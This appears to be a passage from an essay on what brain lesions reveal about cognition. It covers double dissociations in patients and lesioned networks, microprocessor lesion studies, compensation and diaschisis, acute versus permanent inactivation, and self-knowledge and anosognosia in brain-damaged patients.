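Even when the scores cross and the differences are large, neuropsychologists have to assume several things about damage to infer the structure of a healthy brain from patients. One is that damage removes parts without creating new ones, which Alfonso Caramazza called transparency. Max Coltheart, who called it subtractivity, wrote that brain damage "can subtract from the system, but cannot add to it". If damage could add parts, a patient's performance might reflect a part that no healthy person has.

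Patients who find another way to do a task don't necessarily violate the assumption, because they may be using intact parts in a new way. But their scores no longer directly show what the injury took away. Recovery can also distort the pattern of scores. When Welbourne and Lambon Ralph retrained a damaged network that reads single words, small differences between types of word grew into a strong dissociation.

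Researchers also assume that healthy people share the same basic architecture. HM and KF were different people, so their scores constrain a single model of memory only if their memory systems had the same parts before the damage.

Inferences from dissociations also assume that the effects of damage are local, so undamaged parts keep working as before. Martha Farah criticised this assumption in 1994, arguing that in a highly interactive system, damage to one part changes what the others do. In a commentary that year, *Parallel distributed-processing challenges the strong modularity hypothesis, not the locality assumption*, Plaut disagreed about which assumption was challenged. Another objection to locality in brains is that a region can lose function because a damaged region stops sending it signals, an effect known as diaschisis.

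Language models satisfy some of these assumptions better than brains do. Zeroing some weights leaves the others unchanged, and two copies of a model have identical architectures and weights. But the locality assumption can still fail, because later components can respond to an ablation.

### Plaut's network

In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) tested the inference directly by lesioning an artificial network whose structure he knew. The network came from earlier work by Plaut and Shallice on deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which patients make errors such as reading "daughter" as "sister". It learned to turn a word's spelling into its meaning, which the researchers represented as a set of semantic features. Concrete words such as "bed" had more features than abstract words such as "fact".

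Activity passed from spelling units through a layer of intermediate units to the semantic units, and this feedforward pathway produced a rough version of the word's meaning. The semantic units also exchanged signals with a set of "clean-up" units, and this recurrent loop pulled the rough version towards the exact meaning. Both pathways processed every word, and no part of the network was reserved for concrete or abstract words.

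Removing 20% of the connections from the spelling units to the intermediate units severely impaired the reading of abstract words but relatively spared concrete words. Removing 70% of the connections from the semantic units to the clean-up units impaired concrete words more than abstract ones. Neurologists had described patients with each pattern. Someone following the usual reasoning would have wrongly inferred one module for concrete words and another for abstract words.

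This happened because the two kinds of word relied on each pathway to different degrees. Concrete words had more features, and those features tended to occur together, so the clean-up loop could often recover a concrete word from a poor first approximation. Damage to the feedforward pathway therefore impaired concrete words less. The loop helped less with abstract words, so damage to the loop impaired them less. This is the case Shallice described, in which two tasks share two components but each task depends more on a different one.

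Bullinaria thinks the disagreement is largely about terminology. Bullinaria and Nick Chater had earlier concluded that a fully distributed network, in which all units take part in everything, can produce only single dissociations, provided it is large enough that individual units don't act as small modules. Plaut's network had two pathways with different jobs. On Bullinaria's view, the double dissociation correctly revealed two parts, and the mistake would be to label them "concrete" and "abstract". That seems right to me for the average results, but it doesn't cover everything Plaut found. Malharin and colleagues note that random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit, even though each pathway had a typical one.

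Malharin and colleagues repeated the test in a simpler network with no intermediate layer. It had 51 units for letters, 113 for semantic features and a vocabulary of 80 words. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random, which gave them 100 simulated patients at each level of damage. When they cut connections between spelling and meaning, most networks did worse on abstract words, but at every level some did worse on concrete words. When they cut connections among the semantic units, nearly all did worse on concrete words. However, they counted any network with a larger error on one kind of word as disproportionately impaired, so many of those differences might not pass a test like Crawford and Garthwaite's.

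### Chance and the best explanation

If random damage to a single pathway can impair either of two abilities more than the other, a large enough group of patients will include some pairs with opposite deficits by chance. Juola and Plunkett argue this in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, where they describe apparent double dissociations in a single-route network as the tails of a bell curve.

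Kim Plunkett and Bandelow later measured how often random damage to a network produces dissociations. They trained one network to form English plurals and past tenses, then lesioned copies of it 13,720 times, each time removing a random 1% of the connections. They counted a type of word as spared if the network kept at least 95% of its original performance on it, and as impaired if the network kept no more than half. Regular verbs were spared and irregular verbs impaired in 126 copies, and the reverse happened in one.

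Davies accepts that such results refute any rule that leads with certainty from a double dissociation to separate modules, but doubts that neuropsychologists ever relied on one. In this account they argue as other scientists do, by asking which of the available theories best explains the evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the effect of a double dissociation (DD) on the odds between a two-route and a one-route theory:

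P(two routes | DD) / P(one route | DD) = [P(DD | two routes) / P(DD | one route)] × [P(two routes) / P(one route)]

Davies uses the lesioned networks to estimate P(DD | one route) at about 1.3 in a million, the chance that two randomly chosen copies show opposite dissociations (2 × 126/13,720 × 1/13,720). Davies suggests estimating P(DD | two routes) by lesioning a two-route network in the same way. If that probability were higher, a double dissociation would favour two routes, though strong evidence from elsewhere could still outweigh it.

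The tiny figure exaggerates the case against a single route, however. Neuropsychologists look for striking cases to publish rather than picking two patients at random, so the relevant probability is the chance of finding such a pair anywhere among all the patients examined. Plunkett and Bandelow did find an opposite pair after searching enough copies. The lopsided count of 126 to 1 may be more informative. Plunkett and Bandelow note that single-route accounts, unlike modular ones, predict that one dissociation will be more common than the other.

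Lesion sites also matter. Teuber's definition required the two patients to have damage in different places, but cognitive neuropsychologists, who were more interested in the mind than in the brain, dropped this condition. Plunkett and Bandelow agree with Davies that a double dissociation carries more weight when the lesions don't overlap. Luck is a poor explanation when damage at one site repeatedly produces one pattern and damage at another repeatedly produces the opposite.

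### The charge of circularity

Guy Van Orden, Bruce Pennington and Gregory Stone objected in 2001 that inferring modules from dissociations presupposes what it is meant to establish. Researchers look for "pure" cases, in which damage has affected only one module. But which cases count as pure depends on which modules a researcher already believes in, and no fixed criteria settle this. When a case turns out to be impure, a defender of modules can always look for a purer one.

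Dunn and Kirsner (2003) returned to the subject in *What can we infer from double dissociations?*, and other researchers replied in the same journal. Alan Baddeley's reply was titled *Double dissociations: Not magic, but still useful*. Coltheart and Davies defended inference to the best explanation, which Davies later set out at length. A double dissociation only has to make one theory more probable than its rivals, not prove that there are modules. Reaction times and other psychological data also only make one theory more probable than another.

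KF's case supports this reply because it overturned a model that Shallice himself had accepted, so the researchers weren't simply finding what they had assumed. But Van Orden and colleagues have a point, because the replacement model was also modular. The case tested a particular arrangement of modules, not modularity itself. Testing that broader assumption requires a rival theory that has no dedicated modules and makes its own predictions, and networks such as Plaut's provided one.

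Research on reading shows how hard it can be to choose between such theories. In Coltheart's dual-route model, one route looks up whole words and another converts letters into sounds by rule. On this account, KT has trouble with irregular words because the first route is damaged, and WB has trouble with invented words because the second is damaged. In the model proposed by Plaut and colleagues, a direct route from spelling to sound can learn to read all kinds of words, including irregular ones, and a route through meaning also helps to read real words.

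The two routes in this second model are partly redundant, so a person can lose the route through meaning completely and still read irregular words normally. Some patients with damaged knowledge of meanings do read them normally. Plaut explained this by proposing that people differ in how much the direct route has learned before the injury. Coltheart called the explanation circular and unfalsifiable, because the only evidence of how good a patient's direct route had been was how well the patient read after the injury. With an artificial network, researchers can check how good the direct route was by testing the intact version.

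### Lesioning a microprocessor

Even when researchers know exactly what they lesioned, they can misinterpret the results. In *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, Chater and Ganis lesioned a simple electrical system and argued that double dissociations typically fail to reveal the modules of a modular system. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used a simulation of a much larger system, the MOS 6502 chip in the Apple I, and applied standard neuroscience methods to it, including lesions.

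Jonas and Kording damaged the simulated chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They counted a lesion as harmful if the game failed to draw its first frame.

| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None of the games affected | 1,565 |
| One game stopped | 186 |
| Two games stopped | 200 |
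| All three games stopped | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one transistor too many.)

Some transistors were necessary for one game only. If one lesion stops Donkey Kong but spares Space Invaders, and a lesion at a different site does the reverse, the two form a double dissociation by Teuber's definition, with no measurement noise. Yet the transistors aren't specific to either game in any useful sense. They carry out simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that some games need while starting up and others don't. Jonas and Kording call the apparent specialisation "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would carry over to other games.

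The lesions showed that the games differ in which transistors they need to reach the first frame. The mistake is to go further and name a component after the task its loss disrupts. Jonas and Kording concede that the tasks were part of the problem, and that the lesions could have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. They also accept that damaging larger pieces, such as the whole graphics chip, might separate functions roughly, though they wouldn't call that understanding.

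The 1,565 harmless lesions need equal caution, because a transistor might do nothing before the first frame and matter a great deal once play begins. The results also depend on the form of damage. Jonas and Kording forced transistors permanently on instead of removing them. If a transistor is already on whenever the game needs it, this lesion would appear harmless, however important the transistor was. A transistor that should be off most of the time would send false signals to the rest of the chip, which is spoofing in Li and Janson's sense.

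Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from a chip to a brain. Brains do far more processing in parallel, and a neuron has many more inputs than a transistor. The chip is in some ways easier to study, because it is deterministic, every part can be inspected, and no part can learn to take over another's work.

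## How can the rest of the brain hide or spread the effects of damage?

Unlike a microprocessor with a broken transistor, a brain begins to change within minutes of an injury. Other regions may take over some of the lost work, which makes the damaged part seem less important than it was. Distant regions that have lost their input may also stop working properly, which makes the deficit larger or suggests the wrong cause.

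### How other regions make up for a loss

In primates, both the frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain can start a saccade, a quick movement of the eyes to a new target. Both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes, and electrically stimulating either one produces a saccade. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques in animals, an animal that permanently loses one of the two has trouble with saccades only for a while, but an animal that loses both has lasting trouble. A researcher who destroyed only one structure in each animal and tested the animals after they had recovered would wrongly conclude that neither structure contributes to saccades.

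Neuroscientists call this arrangement degeneracy, which *Interpreting and Utilising Intersubject Variability in Brain Function* defines as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function. For example, either hand can lift a cup. *Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions* (2004) distinguishes systems that are active together from those that stay latent while another does the task. Losing one of two redundant active systems should cause no deficit, even briefly, whereas a latent system may need time to take over. Cathy Price and Karl Friston pointed out in 2002 that lesions of single regions can miss every member of a degenerate set, because each is sufficient for the task and none is necessary.

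Different people may also rely on different systems. For example, how much a reader uses the whole-word route or the letter-to-sound route of Coltheart's model depends partly on how they learned to read. The same lesion could then disable one patient but not another, which makes pairs such as HM and KF harder to interpret.

Recovery after damage to the primary visual cortex is slower. *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision* recounts that monkeys that have lost part of this region can't detect spots of light in the corresponding part of the visual field. A month or two later, they can detect the spots and make saccades to them. Mohler and Wurtz found that destroying only the superior colliculus left detection intact and disturbed saccades briefly at most. Destroying both regions left the monkeys completely blind in the parts of the visual field that both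 lesions affected. The colliculus therefore contributed heavily to the recovered vision. But it couldn't immediately make up for the loss of the cortex, since the monkeys couldn't see the spots straight after the cortical damage, when the colliculus was still there.

Patients can also relearn a task by practising it with the tissue they have left, though exercise alone may not be enough. *Recovery after brain injury* describes an experiment in which uninjured squirrel monkeys took food pellets from either a large or a small well. The area of motor cortex devoted to the fingers didn't change in monkeys that practised on the large well, where their ordinary grasp worked, but it expanded in those that had to learn to use one or two fingers in the small well. A language model whose weights stay fixed after a lesion can't recover by relearning.

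Finally, a patient may find another way to do the task, such as using the other hand. The table gives the typical time course of each process and the evidence that would support it.

| Process | Time course | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | No deficit, even at first | Removing the second structure as well produces the deficit |
| Latent system takes over | A deficit that may be very short | A region that was quiet during the task becomes active, and removing it brings the deficit back |
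| Relearning | Days to months | Performance improves with practice and not without it |
| New strategy | As soon as the patient finds one | Movements, errors or reaction times differ from those before the injury |

### Diaschisis

In the 1870s, Jean-Martin Charcot and Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard argued at the French Society of Biology over whether a brain lesion acts at a distance. Charcot defended the view that each function has its own place in the brain. Brown-Séquard thought that part of a patient's deficit could come from regions far from the damage. In 1914 the neurologist Constantin von Monakow gave this effect the name diaschisis. Carrera and Tononi (2014), in *Diaschisis*, list the four parts of von Monakow's definition:

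1. There is a lesion in one place.
2. A distant region loses its excitability.
3. The lesion has interrupted the connections between the two.
4. The effect diminishes over time.

For decades neurologists could hardly test for diaschisis, and they tended to blame it for any symptom that the lesion didn't explain. From the late 1970s they could measure metabolism and blood flow across the living brain, and they found that a stroke in one cerebral hemisphere often reduces both in the opposite half of the cerebellum, which has lost excitatory input. Yet nobody has tied this effect, called crossed cerebellar diaschisis, to a definite symptom, so a region can use less energy without any measurable effect on behaviour.

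Damage below the cortex gives better evidence of a clinical effect. One patient with a stroke in the left anterior thalamus had severe amnesia, and a scan showed reduced glucose use in the posterior cingulate cortex, which the stroke hadn't damaged. Strokes in other parts of the thalamus can produce apathy almost identical to that seen after frontal lobe damage. If reduced activity in the cortex causes these symptoms, someone who looked only at the site of the stroke would wrongly attribute the cortex's functions to the thalamus.

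Carrera and Tononi count a remote change as diaschisis only if the injury causes it directly, it correlates with behaviour and it tends to return to normal. They distinguish several types:

| Type | What changes away from the lesion |
|---|---|
| At rest | A region uses less energy when the person isn't doing a task |
| Functional | A region responds too weakly or too strongly to a task or stimulus |
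| Dynamic (a subtype of functional) | A region responds abnormally in some tasks but not in others |
| Connectional | The coupling between two regions becomes stronger or weaker |
| Connectomal | The organisation of the whole network changes |

In 2001, Price and colleagues measured the dynamic type in four patients with lesions of Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe involved in speech. When the patients read, functional MRI showed less activity than normal in an undamaged region at the back of the lower temporal lobe. In one patient, however, a task about word meanings activated that region. The region could still work, but during reading it apparently lacked the input that Broca's area normally supplies. A scan during reading alone would have made it look permanently inactive.

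Connectional diaschisis sometimes tracks symptoms more closely. In 11 patients with strokes in the right cortex, He and colleagues (2007) found weaker coupling between the left and right parietal lobes. The loss of coupling correlated with the patients' attention problems and later resolved completely.

### When the link is lost

A lesion can also cut the connection between two regions that both still work. In 1892 Joseph Jules Dejerine described a patient who could write but couldn't read. A stroke had destroyed part of the left occipital lobe, so the patient saw only the left half of the visual field, using the right occipital lobe. The stroke had also damaged the back of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres. The right hemisphere could still process the sight of words, and the language areas in the left hemisphere could still produce written words, but visual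 information couldn't get from one to the other.

In diaschisis, the distant region's own activity is abnormal, whereas after a disconnection the region may work normally on anything that doesn't need the missing link. The two are hard to tell apart in Price's patient, whose temporal region failed in one task and responded in another. In *Brain disconnections link structural connectivity with function and behaviour*, Thiebaut de Schotten, Foulon and Nachev (2020) used 1,333 stroke lesions to map which connections strokes tend to cut, and assigned 590 functions to the brain's white matter, the tissue that carries its long-range connections. A conventional lesion map would attribute the loss of a function to the tissue at the site of the stroke, even if that tissue only carried signals between other regions.

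### Sudden inactivation and permanent lesions

Silencing a region for minutes with a drug, or for milliseconds with light, usually has more severe effects than permanently lesioning it. Many researchers think this is because a permanent lesion gives the brain time to compensate, and that sudden inactivation therefore gives a truer picture of what the region does. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) tested another explanation in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*. Silencing one region might suddenly disrupt others that can do the task without it.

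Otchy and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for a drink of water. Each rat settled on its own precise sequence of paw movements. An earlier study had first tested rats five to ten days after destroying their motor cortex, and found that they could still perform the sequence. Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the motor cortex of five trained rats. The rats' timing became much worse and their paw movements lost their usual form, although the drug probably reached far less tissue than the lesions had destroyed. The researchers later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and it performed normally ten days after the operation.

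In five other rats, the researchers used light to stimulate neurons in the motor cortex at the first lever press. This disrupted the skill too, even though the same stimulation caused no visible movement when the rats were at rest.

The second half of the study used zebra finches, whose courtship song depends on a region called HVC. Another region, Nif, sends excitatory signals to HVC. Five birds that lost Nif on both sides sang normally when they resumed singing two days later. When the researchers silenced Nif with muscimol in five other birds, the birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their song resembled the babbling of young birds or of adults without an HVC. Injecting the drug slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so leakage into HVC didn't explain the abnormal song.

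After surgery, finches usually don't sing for a day or two, so these experiments couldn't show what happens in the first hours after a permanent lesion. Otchy and colleagues therefore implanted electrodes in advance, destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current while the birds were awake, and recorded from HVC throughout. The current destroyed more than 80% of Nif in 4 of 11 birds. In those four:

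- HVC's activity outside song dropped at once and recovered with a time constant of about 3.4 hours.
- The birds started singing again after a little over an hour on average, and some of the first songs were badly degraded.
- The song was reliably back to its old form by the second day.
- By the third day, HVC's activity during song differed from its earlier pattern no more than normal drift in the recordings would explain.

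HVC's activity changed more when the current had destroyed more of Nif, which suggests that the loss of Nif caused the change, rather than the shock of the current.

Relearning can't explain the recovery, because the rats with motor cortex lesions hadn't practised before their first test and the birds with surgical lesions hadn't sung for two days, yet both returned to their own individual patterns. Otchy and colleagues propose that neurons in HVC adjusted their excitability until they fired at their usual rate again. They simulated HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons triggers the next. Without input from Nif, many neurons failed to reach their firing threshold, so activity travelled more slowly and often died out early. The real birds also sang more slowly and broke off more often at first. When the simulated neurons adjusted their excitability, the chain recovered. The simulation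 shows that this mechanism could work, but Otchy and colleagues don't exclude others.

They call a region permissive for a behaviour if the behaviour needs the region's activity in the short term but draws no essential information from it. An instructive region supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. On this account, motor cortex is permissive for performing the lever sequence but instructive for learning it, because rats without motor cortex can't acquire the skill. Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, later found the same division in the pathway from motor cortex to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Silencing the neurons in this pathway prevented learning but didn't affect a skill the rats already had. Silencing the thalamic neurons that project to the striatum disrupted the learned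 skill, and the rats couldn't relearn it.

This explanation may not account for every such discrepancy. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* reports that when researchers suddenly inhibited the cortex of mice reaching for a food pellet, the mice could neither start nor complete the reach. The researchers suggest that reaching for an object at a precise location may need the cortex, whereas timing two lever presses doesn't. A difference between tasks can't explain the results of Otchy and colleagues, who used the same task for both kinds of damage. But it could explain why sudden inhibition stopped the mice from reaching. To find out, researchers would have to test mice with permanent cortical lesions on the same reach.

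Species also differ in how well they recover from damage to motor cortex. *A robust role for motor cortex* notes that people usually keep some weakness or loss of control. Monkeys recover most movements apart from fine control of the fingers, and other mammals often recover even more fully. The results in rats therefore don't show that human motor cortex is merely permissive for skilled movement.

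*What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on hearing, mentions the proposal that recovery from a permanent lesion shows a region to be permissive. Recovery alone isn't enough, because an animal that loses an instructive region might relearn the task another way. Otchy and colleagues' argument therefore depends on their having ruled out practice as the cause of recovery.

### When a second lesion restores an ability

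In 1966 James Sprague removed a large area of visual cortex from one side of the brain in cats. The cats stopped responding to objects in the opposite half of the visual field. When he then removed the superior colliculus on the other side of the brain, they responded to objects in that half of the visual field again. Cutting the fibres between the two colliculi had a similar effect.

In the usual explanation, described in *Perturbation-driven paradoxical facilitation of visuospatial function*, each colliculus inhibits the other. Losing the visual cortex on one side also impairs the colliculus on that side, and the opposite colliculus keeps suppressing it. The second lesion removes the suppression. Other experiments support the idea that the first lesion disables a working structure. In *Interhemispheric visual competition after multisensory reversal of hemianopia*, animals blind in one half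 of the visual field after such a lesion regained sight there through training with paired sounds and lights, although the visual cortex was still missing. When researchers showed them equally bright lights on both sides, two of the three animals preferred the side that had been blind.

Similar effects have been reported in rodents and people. *A frontal transcallosal inhibition loop mediates interhemispheric balance in visuospatial processing* reports that inactivating a frontal region on one side gave rodents a bias in a visual task, and inactivating it on both sides removed the bias. The researchers caution that other structures might have compensated after the double inactivation. *Cortical Visual Impairment in Childhood* describes an adult with a midbrain tumour who began to ignore the left side of space and recovered after damage to the colliculus on the other side. This single case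 is much weaker evidence than an experiment in cats. Fecteau, Pascual-Leone and Théoret (2006), in *Paradoxical Facilitation of Attention in Healthy Humans*, review studies in which briefly disrupting one region with magnetic pulses improved healthy people's attention.

Sprague's first lesion suggests that cats need the visual cortex to respond to objects on one side. The second shows that the remaining brain could produce at least some of those responses all along. The colliculus's effect on the task depends on what else is intact, so the improvement after the second lesion doesn't mean that the colliculus exists to impair vision.

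*Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016) concludes that, strictly speaking, researchers can work out each region's contribution only by testing every combination of intact and damaged regions. The invented scores below show why. They are percentages of correct responses for two pairs of regions, A and B.

| Removed | Sprague-like pair (A = visual cortex, B = opposite colliculus) | Redundant pair (A = frontal eye field, B = superior colliculus) |
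|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 |
| A | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | 100 |
| Both | 60 | 0 |

Removing only B makes no difference in either column, but B hinders performance in the first pair once A is gone, and sustains it in the second. Zavaglia and colleagues summarise such scores with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. It averages what a region adds over every order in which the regions could join. For two regions, that is

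value of A = ½ × (score with both − score with B only) + ½ × (score with A only − score with neither)

In the Sprague-like pair, A gets ½ × (100 − 0) + ½ × (100 − 60) = 70, and the same calculation gives −30 for B. In the redundant pair, each region gets 50, although removing either one alone causes no deficit.

The number of possible combinations of lesions doubles with each added region. Zavaglia and colleagues divided each hemisphere into eight regions, which gives 256 combinations, but had no more than 77 patients for either hemisphere. They trained a statistical model to predict the missing scores, and the best model for their data was linear. A linear model essentially adds up the effects of separate lesions, so it would be poor at finding an interaction like Sprague's.

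Young, Hilgetag and Scannell argued in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions* (2000) against the general practice of inferring a region's function from the effects of its loss. They simulated the connections between the thalamus and the cortex, damaged parts of the network and calculated how activity fell elsewhere. They then applied the standard rules for inferring function from lesions, and every rule, including double dissociation, readily led to functions being assigned to the wrong structures. The simulation modelled the spread of activity, not behaviour, so it shows how the rules can fail but not how often they have failed with real patients.

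Young and colleagues built a simple network that reproduced normal orienting, its loss after one lesion and its return after a second. Using the known connections and a more formal definition of function, they could work out from the lesion effects what each structure contributed. They stress that knowing the connections is necessary but not sufficient. Alstott, Breakspear and colleagues (2009) ran a larger simulation based on maps of the human brain in *Modeling the Impact of Lesions in the Human Brain*. They also treat the effects of a lesion as highly sensitive to its site and often unpredictable.

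### Timing, repeated lesions and recordings

Because of these findings, researchers began to test soon after the damage and again later, and to control practice in between. A deficit that fades without practice suggests that undamaged regions have regained their normal activity or that a latent system has taken over, while one that fades only with practice suggests relearning. Carrera and Tononi also use timing to decide which remote changes count as diaschisis. In some patients, metabolism in the hemisphere opposite a stroke fell days or weeks afterwards, while the patients were improving. Carrera and Tononi suggest that this may have reflected the degeneration of nerve cells rather than diaschisis.

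Even in an early test, the rest of the brain may already have changed. In *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex*, researchers silenced the motor cortex of monkeys while recording from premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements. Premotor neurons in both hemispheres changed their activity as soon as the monkeys began to have trouble grasping.

A second lesion can reveal what supports a recovered ability, but only if researchers also make that lesion in an otherwise intact animal. If destroying the colliculus alone had blinded Mohler and Wurtz's monkeys, their blindness after both lesions wouldn't have shown that the colliculus had taken over the lost function. Reversible inactivation makes this comparison easier because each animal can serve as its own control, but it can disturb other regions just as the first lesion did.

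Recording from undamaged regions can reveal such disturbances directly, as it did in HVC, but it can't show whether an unusually active region is helping. After a stroke in the right hemisphere, the left motor cortex often becomes more active when the patient moves the weakened left hand, which looks like compensation. But as patients recover, the activity tends to shift back to the right hemisphere, and researchers have tried to promote recovery by suppressing the overactive left side with magnetic stimulation.

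## What has brain damage shown about human self-knowledge?

Researchers who study self-knowledge in people can seldom add a second lesion or choose when to test. They usually meet the patient months or decades after the damage, when the rest of the brain has had plenty of time to adjust. But patients can describe themselves, and researchers can check those descriptions against the facts. Some remain accurate after enormous damage, while others stay the same even though the facts have changed.

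### Patient R

In 1980 herpes simplex encephalitis, a brain infection, destroyed large parts of both sides of a man's brain, damaging three regions that neuroscientists had proposed as essential to self-awareness: the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the medial prefrontal cortex. Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012), in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula*, estimated that the man, whom they call R, had lost about 90% of his insula and 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex. His medial prefrontal cortex was destroyed on the right and badly damaged on the left. R had also lost the hippocampus on both sides, so he could hardly form new memories, and he could no longer smell or taste, but his intelligence remained normal.

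If the three regions were essential, R should have failed tests of self-awareness. He passed most of them about three decades after the infection:

- **Mirror.** An experimenter secretly rubbed black eye shadow on R's nose. Fifteen minutes later R saw himself in a mirror, wiped it off and wondered aloud how it had got there.
- **Photographs.** R made no mistakes in 32 photographs, half of which included him. When the researchers cropped the pictures to show only faces, he recognised himself in 8 of 16, but never took anyone else for himself.
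- **Tickling.** R found the experimenter's tickling stronger than his own, as healthy people do.
- **Control.** R moved a box across a screen with a mouse that worked for anything from none to all of the trial. His ratings of how much control he had fell as his real control fell, and they matched those of healthy people.

The last test is the most informative about self-knowledge, because the researchers varied what R was reporting on and his report changed accordingly. Philippi and colleagues conclude that most aspects of self-awareness don't require the three regions. They think self-awareness probably arises from interactions across a wider network that includes the brainstem, thalamus and back of the cortex.

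An incomplete lesion could also explain the results, since about a quarter of the front of R's left insula seemed to have survived. Philippi and colleagues looked for signs that this remnant still worked. In a healthy brain, activity in this area rises and falls with activity in certain other regions. They found no such link in R, although the other regions were intact.

Redundancy is harder to exclude, and an earlier experiment on R's ability to feel his heartbeat suggests that it does occur. Researchers gave R and healthy people high doses of isoproterenol, a drug that stimulates the heart, and R could feel his heartbeat. When the researchers also numbed the participants' skin, R lost this ability completely, but the healthy people didn't. Philippi and colleagues cite this as evidence that the remnant of R's insula wasn't enough for him to feel his heartbeat. But the result would also be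 expected if people can sense their heartbeat by two routes, one through the skin and one through tissue that R had lost. Philippi and colleagues had no way to block a second route to R's sense of control or his recognition of himself.

Philippi and colleagues admit that other regions might have taken over after the infection. Caregivers recalled that basic aspects of R's self-awareness seemed intact within two weeks, but these reports were informal, and two weeks may be long enough for other regions to take over, since the finches that lost Nif were singing normally again within about two days. Philippi and colleagues rightly add that if R did recover, the damaged regions can't have been necessary. But those regions might still contribute a lot to self-awareness in a healthy brain, just as the frontal eye field contributes to saccades that a monkey can eventually make without it.

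### Stored descriptions of character

R's description of his own personality was stable but out of date. He filled in the same questionnaire twice, a year apart, and his answers agreed slightly better (0.75) than those of healthy people over the same interval (0.71). He rated himself as introverted, but his mother and sister rated him as extraverted, as did the researchers, who had known him for two decades. According to his family, R had been more reserved before the infection. Philippi and colleagues suggest that his amnesia kept him from learning that he had changed.

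The psychologist Stanley Klein and colleagues studied several people with memory loss who could still describe their own character. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* (Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues, 2016) reviews these cases together with KC, a patient of the psychologist Endel Tulving. In the table, episodic memory means memory of particular events, and semantic memory means general knowledge.

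| Patient | Cause | Memory | What the self-description matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| WJ | Head injury | No episodic memory of the previous six months, semantic memory intact | Her own description after her memory returned |
| KC | Motorcycle accident | No episodic memory, semantic memory largely intact | His mother's description of his new personality |
| DB | Cardiac arrest | No episodic memory, semantic memory patchy | His daughter's description of him |
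| KR | Alzheimer's disease | Episodic memory poor, little new semantic learning | Her relatives' description of her earlier personality |

*Sameness and the self* (Klein, 2014) describes a patient, DB, who couldn't recall a single thing he had ever done. He had also forgotten the year of his birth and claimed that the British discovered America in 1812. Yet he rated his own traits as consistently as healthy people of his age. He couldn't have judged whether he was, say, generous by remembering times when he had been. His knowledge of his daughter's traits had not survived as well. Klein infers that people store summaries of their own traits separately from the events behind them, and that these summaries are unusually resistant to damage.

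KR's case is the clearest evidence for a stored summary. Alzheimer's disease had changed her behaviour, but she described the person she used to be. She also described her daughter correctly, but not a caregiver she had known for two and a half years. If KR had based her self-description on her current dispositions, that description should have changed when her behaviour did. Her answers make more sense if she could still consult old summaries of people, including herself, but could no longer revise them or form new ones.

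KC's personality had also changed. *Memory as Social Glue* describes him as thrill-seeking and extroverted before his accident and rather reserved after it, and he knew about the change. *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* attributes the difference between KC and KR to semantic memory. Unlike KR, KC could still learn new facts about himself, even though he couldn't remember the events that taught him those facts.

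Juskenaite and colleagues propose that patients might instead work out the answer when asked. A patient asked whether they are independent might imagine facing a difficult problem and notice whether they feel inclined to ask for help. This "introspective computation" would need no stored facts about the self. It would also explain why DB could rate himself but not his daughter, since nobody can feel another person's inclinations.

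KR's case is a problem for this proposal. Juskenaite and colleagues suggest that she might have imagined her behaviour correctly but failed to see how other people would judge it. They also cite evidence that a failure to update can't be the whole explanation. In one study, people with early Alzheimer's disease reported about as much change in their personality over ten years as healthy people did. Their descriptions of themselves didn't match how their relatives saw their personality, either at present or in the past. People with early frontotemporal dementia are usually unaware of drastic changes in their personality, although their memory is still fairly good.

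Juskenaite and colleagues suggested testing patients soon after their personality changes, before they have had time to learn about the change, but knew of no study that had done so. Patients who compute their self-description afresh should describe their new personality, while those who rely on a stored summary should describe the old one. KC's case can't settle the question because Tulving tested him more than ten years after the accident. For KR and R, a stored summary is the simpler explanation, since it predicts the specific mistake they made. DB's accurate answers fit either explanation.

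Memory loss can damage these summaries. *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory* (Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues, 2023) describes SG, who lost memories from before a period of oxygen deprivation and was less certain of his own traits than healthy people were.

Relatives' ratings are also a rough standard, because healthy people often disagree with others about their own character. Klein argues that what matters is whether a patient's beliefs about their traits remain stable. Stability is good evidence that something is stored, but not that it is self-knowledge, because a description that never changes will become false when the person changes.

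### Anosognosia

An infection had destroyed R's sense of smell, but he insisted that he could smell well. Philippi and colleagues blindfolded him and held a lemon, an onion, some tape and a new pipe cleaner under his nose in turn. He couldn't tell the scented objects from the odourless ones. When they removed the blindfold and he saw the lemon, he said he could smell it. They asked why he had failed a moment earlier, and he replied, "I guess sight makes things easier."

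Anosognosia is the failure to recognise one's own impairment. R's anosognosia was selective. He described himself as "a normal person with a bad memory", although he underestimated how bad it was. Philippi and colleagues point out that people with a heavy cold notice that they can't smell. A cold blocks the input from the nose but spares the brain regions that process smells, which can then detect that the input is missing. R had probably lost both the input and the brain regions that would have detected its absence.

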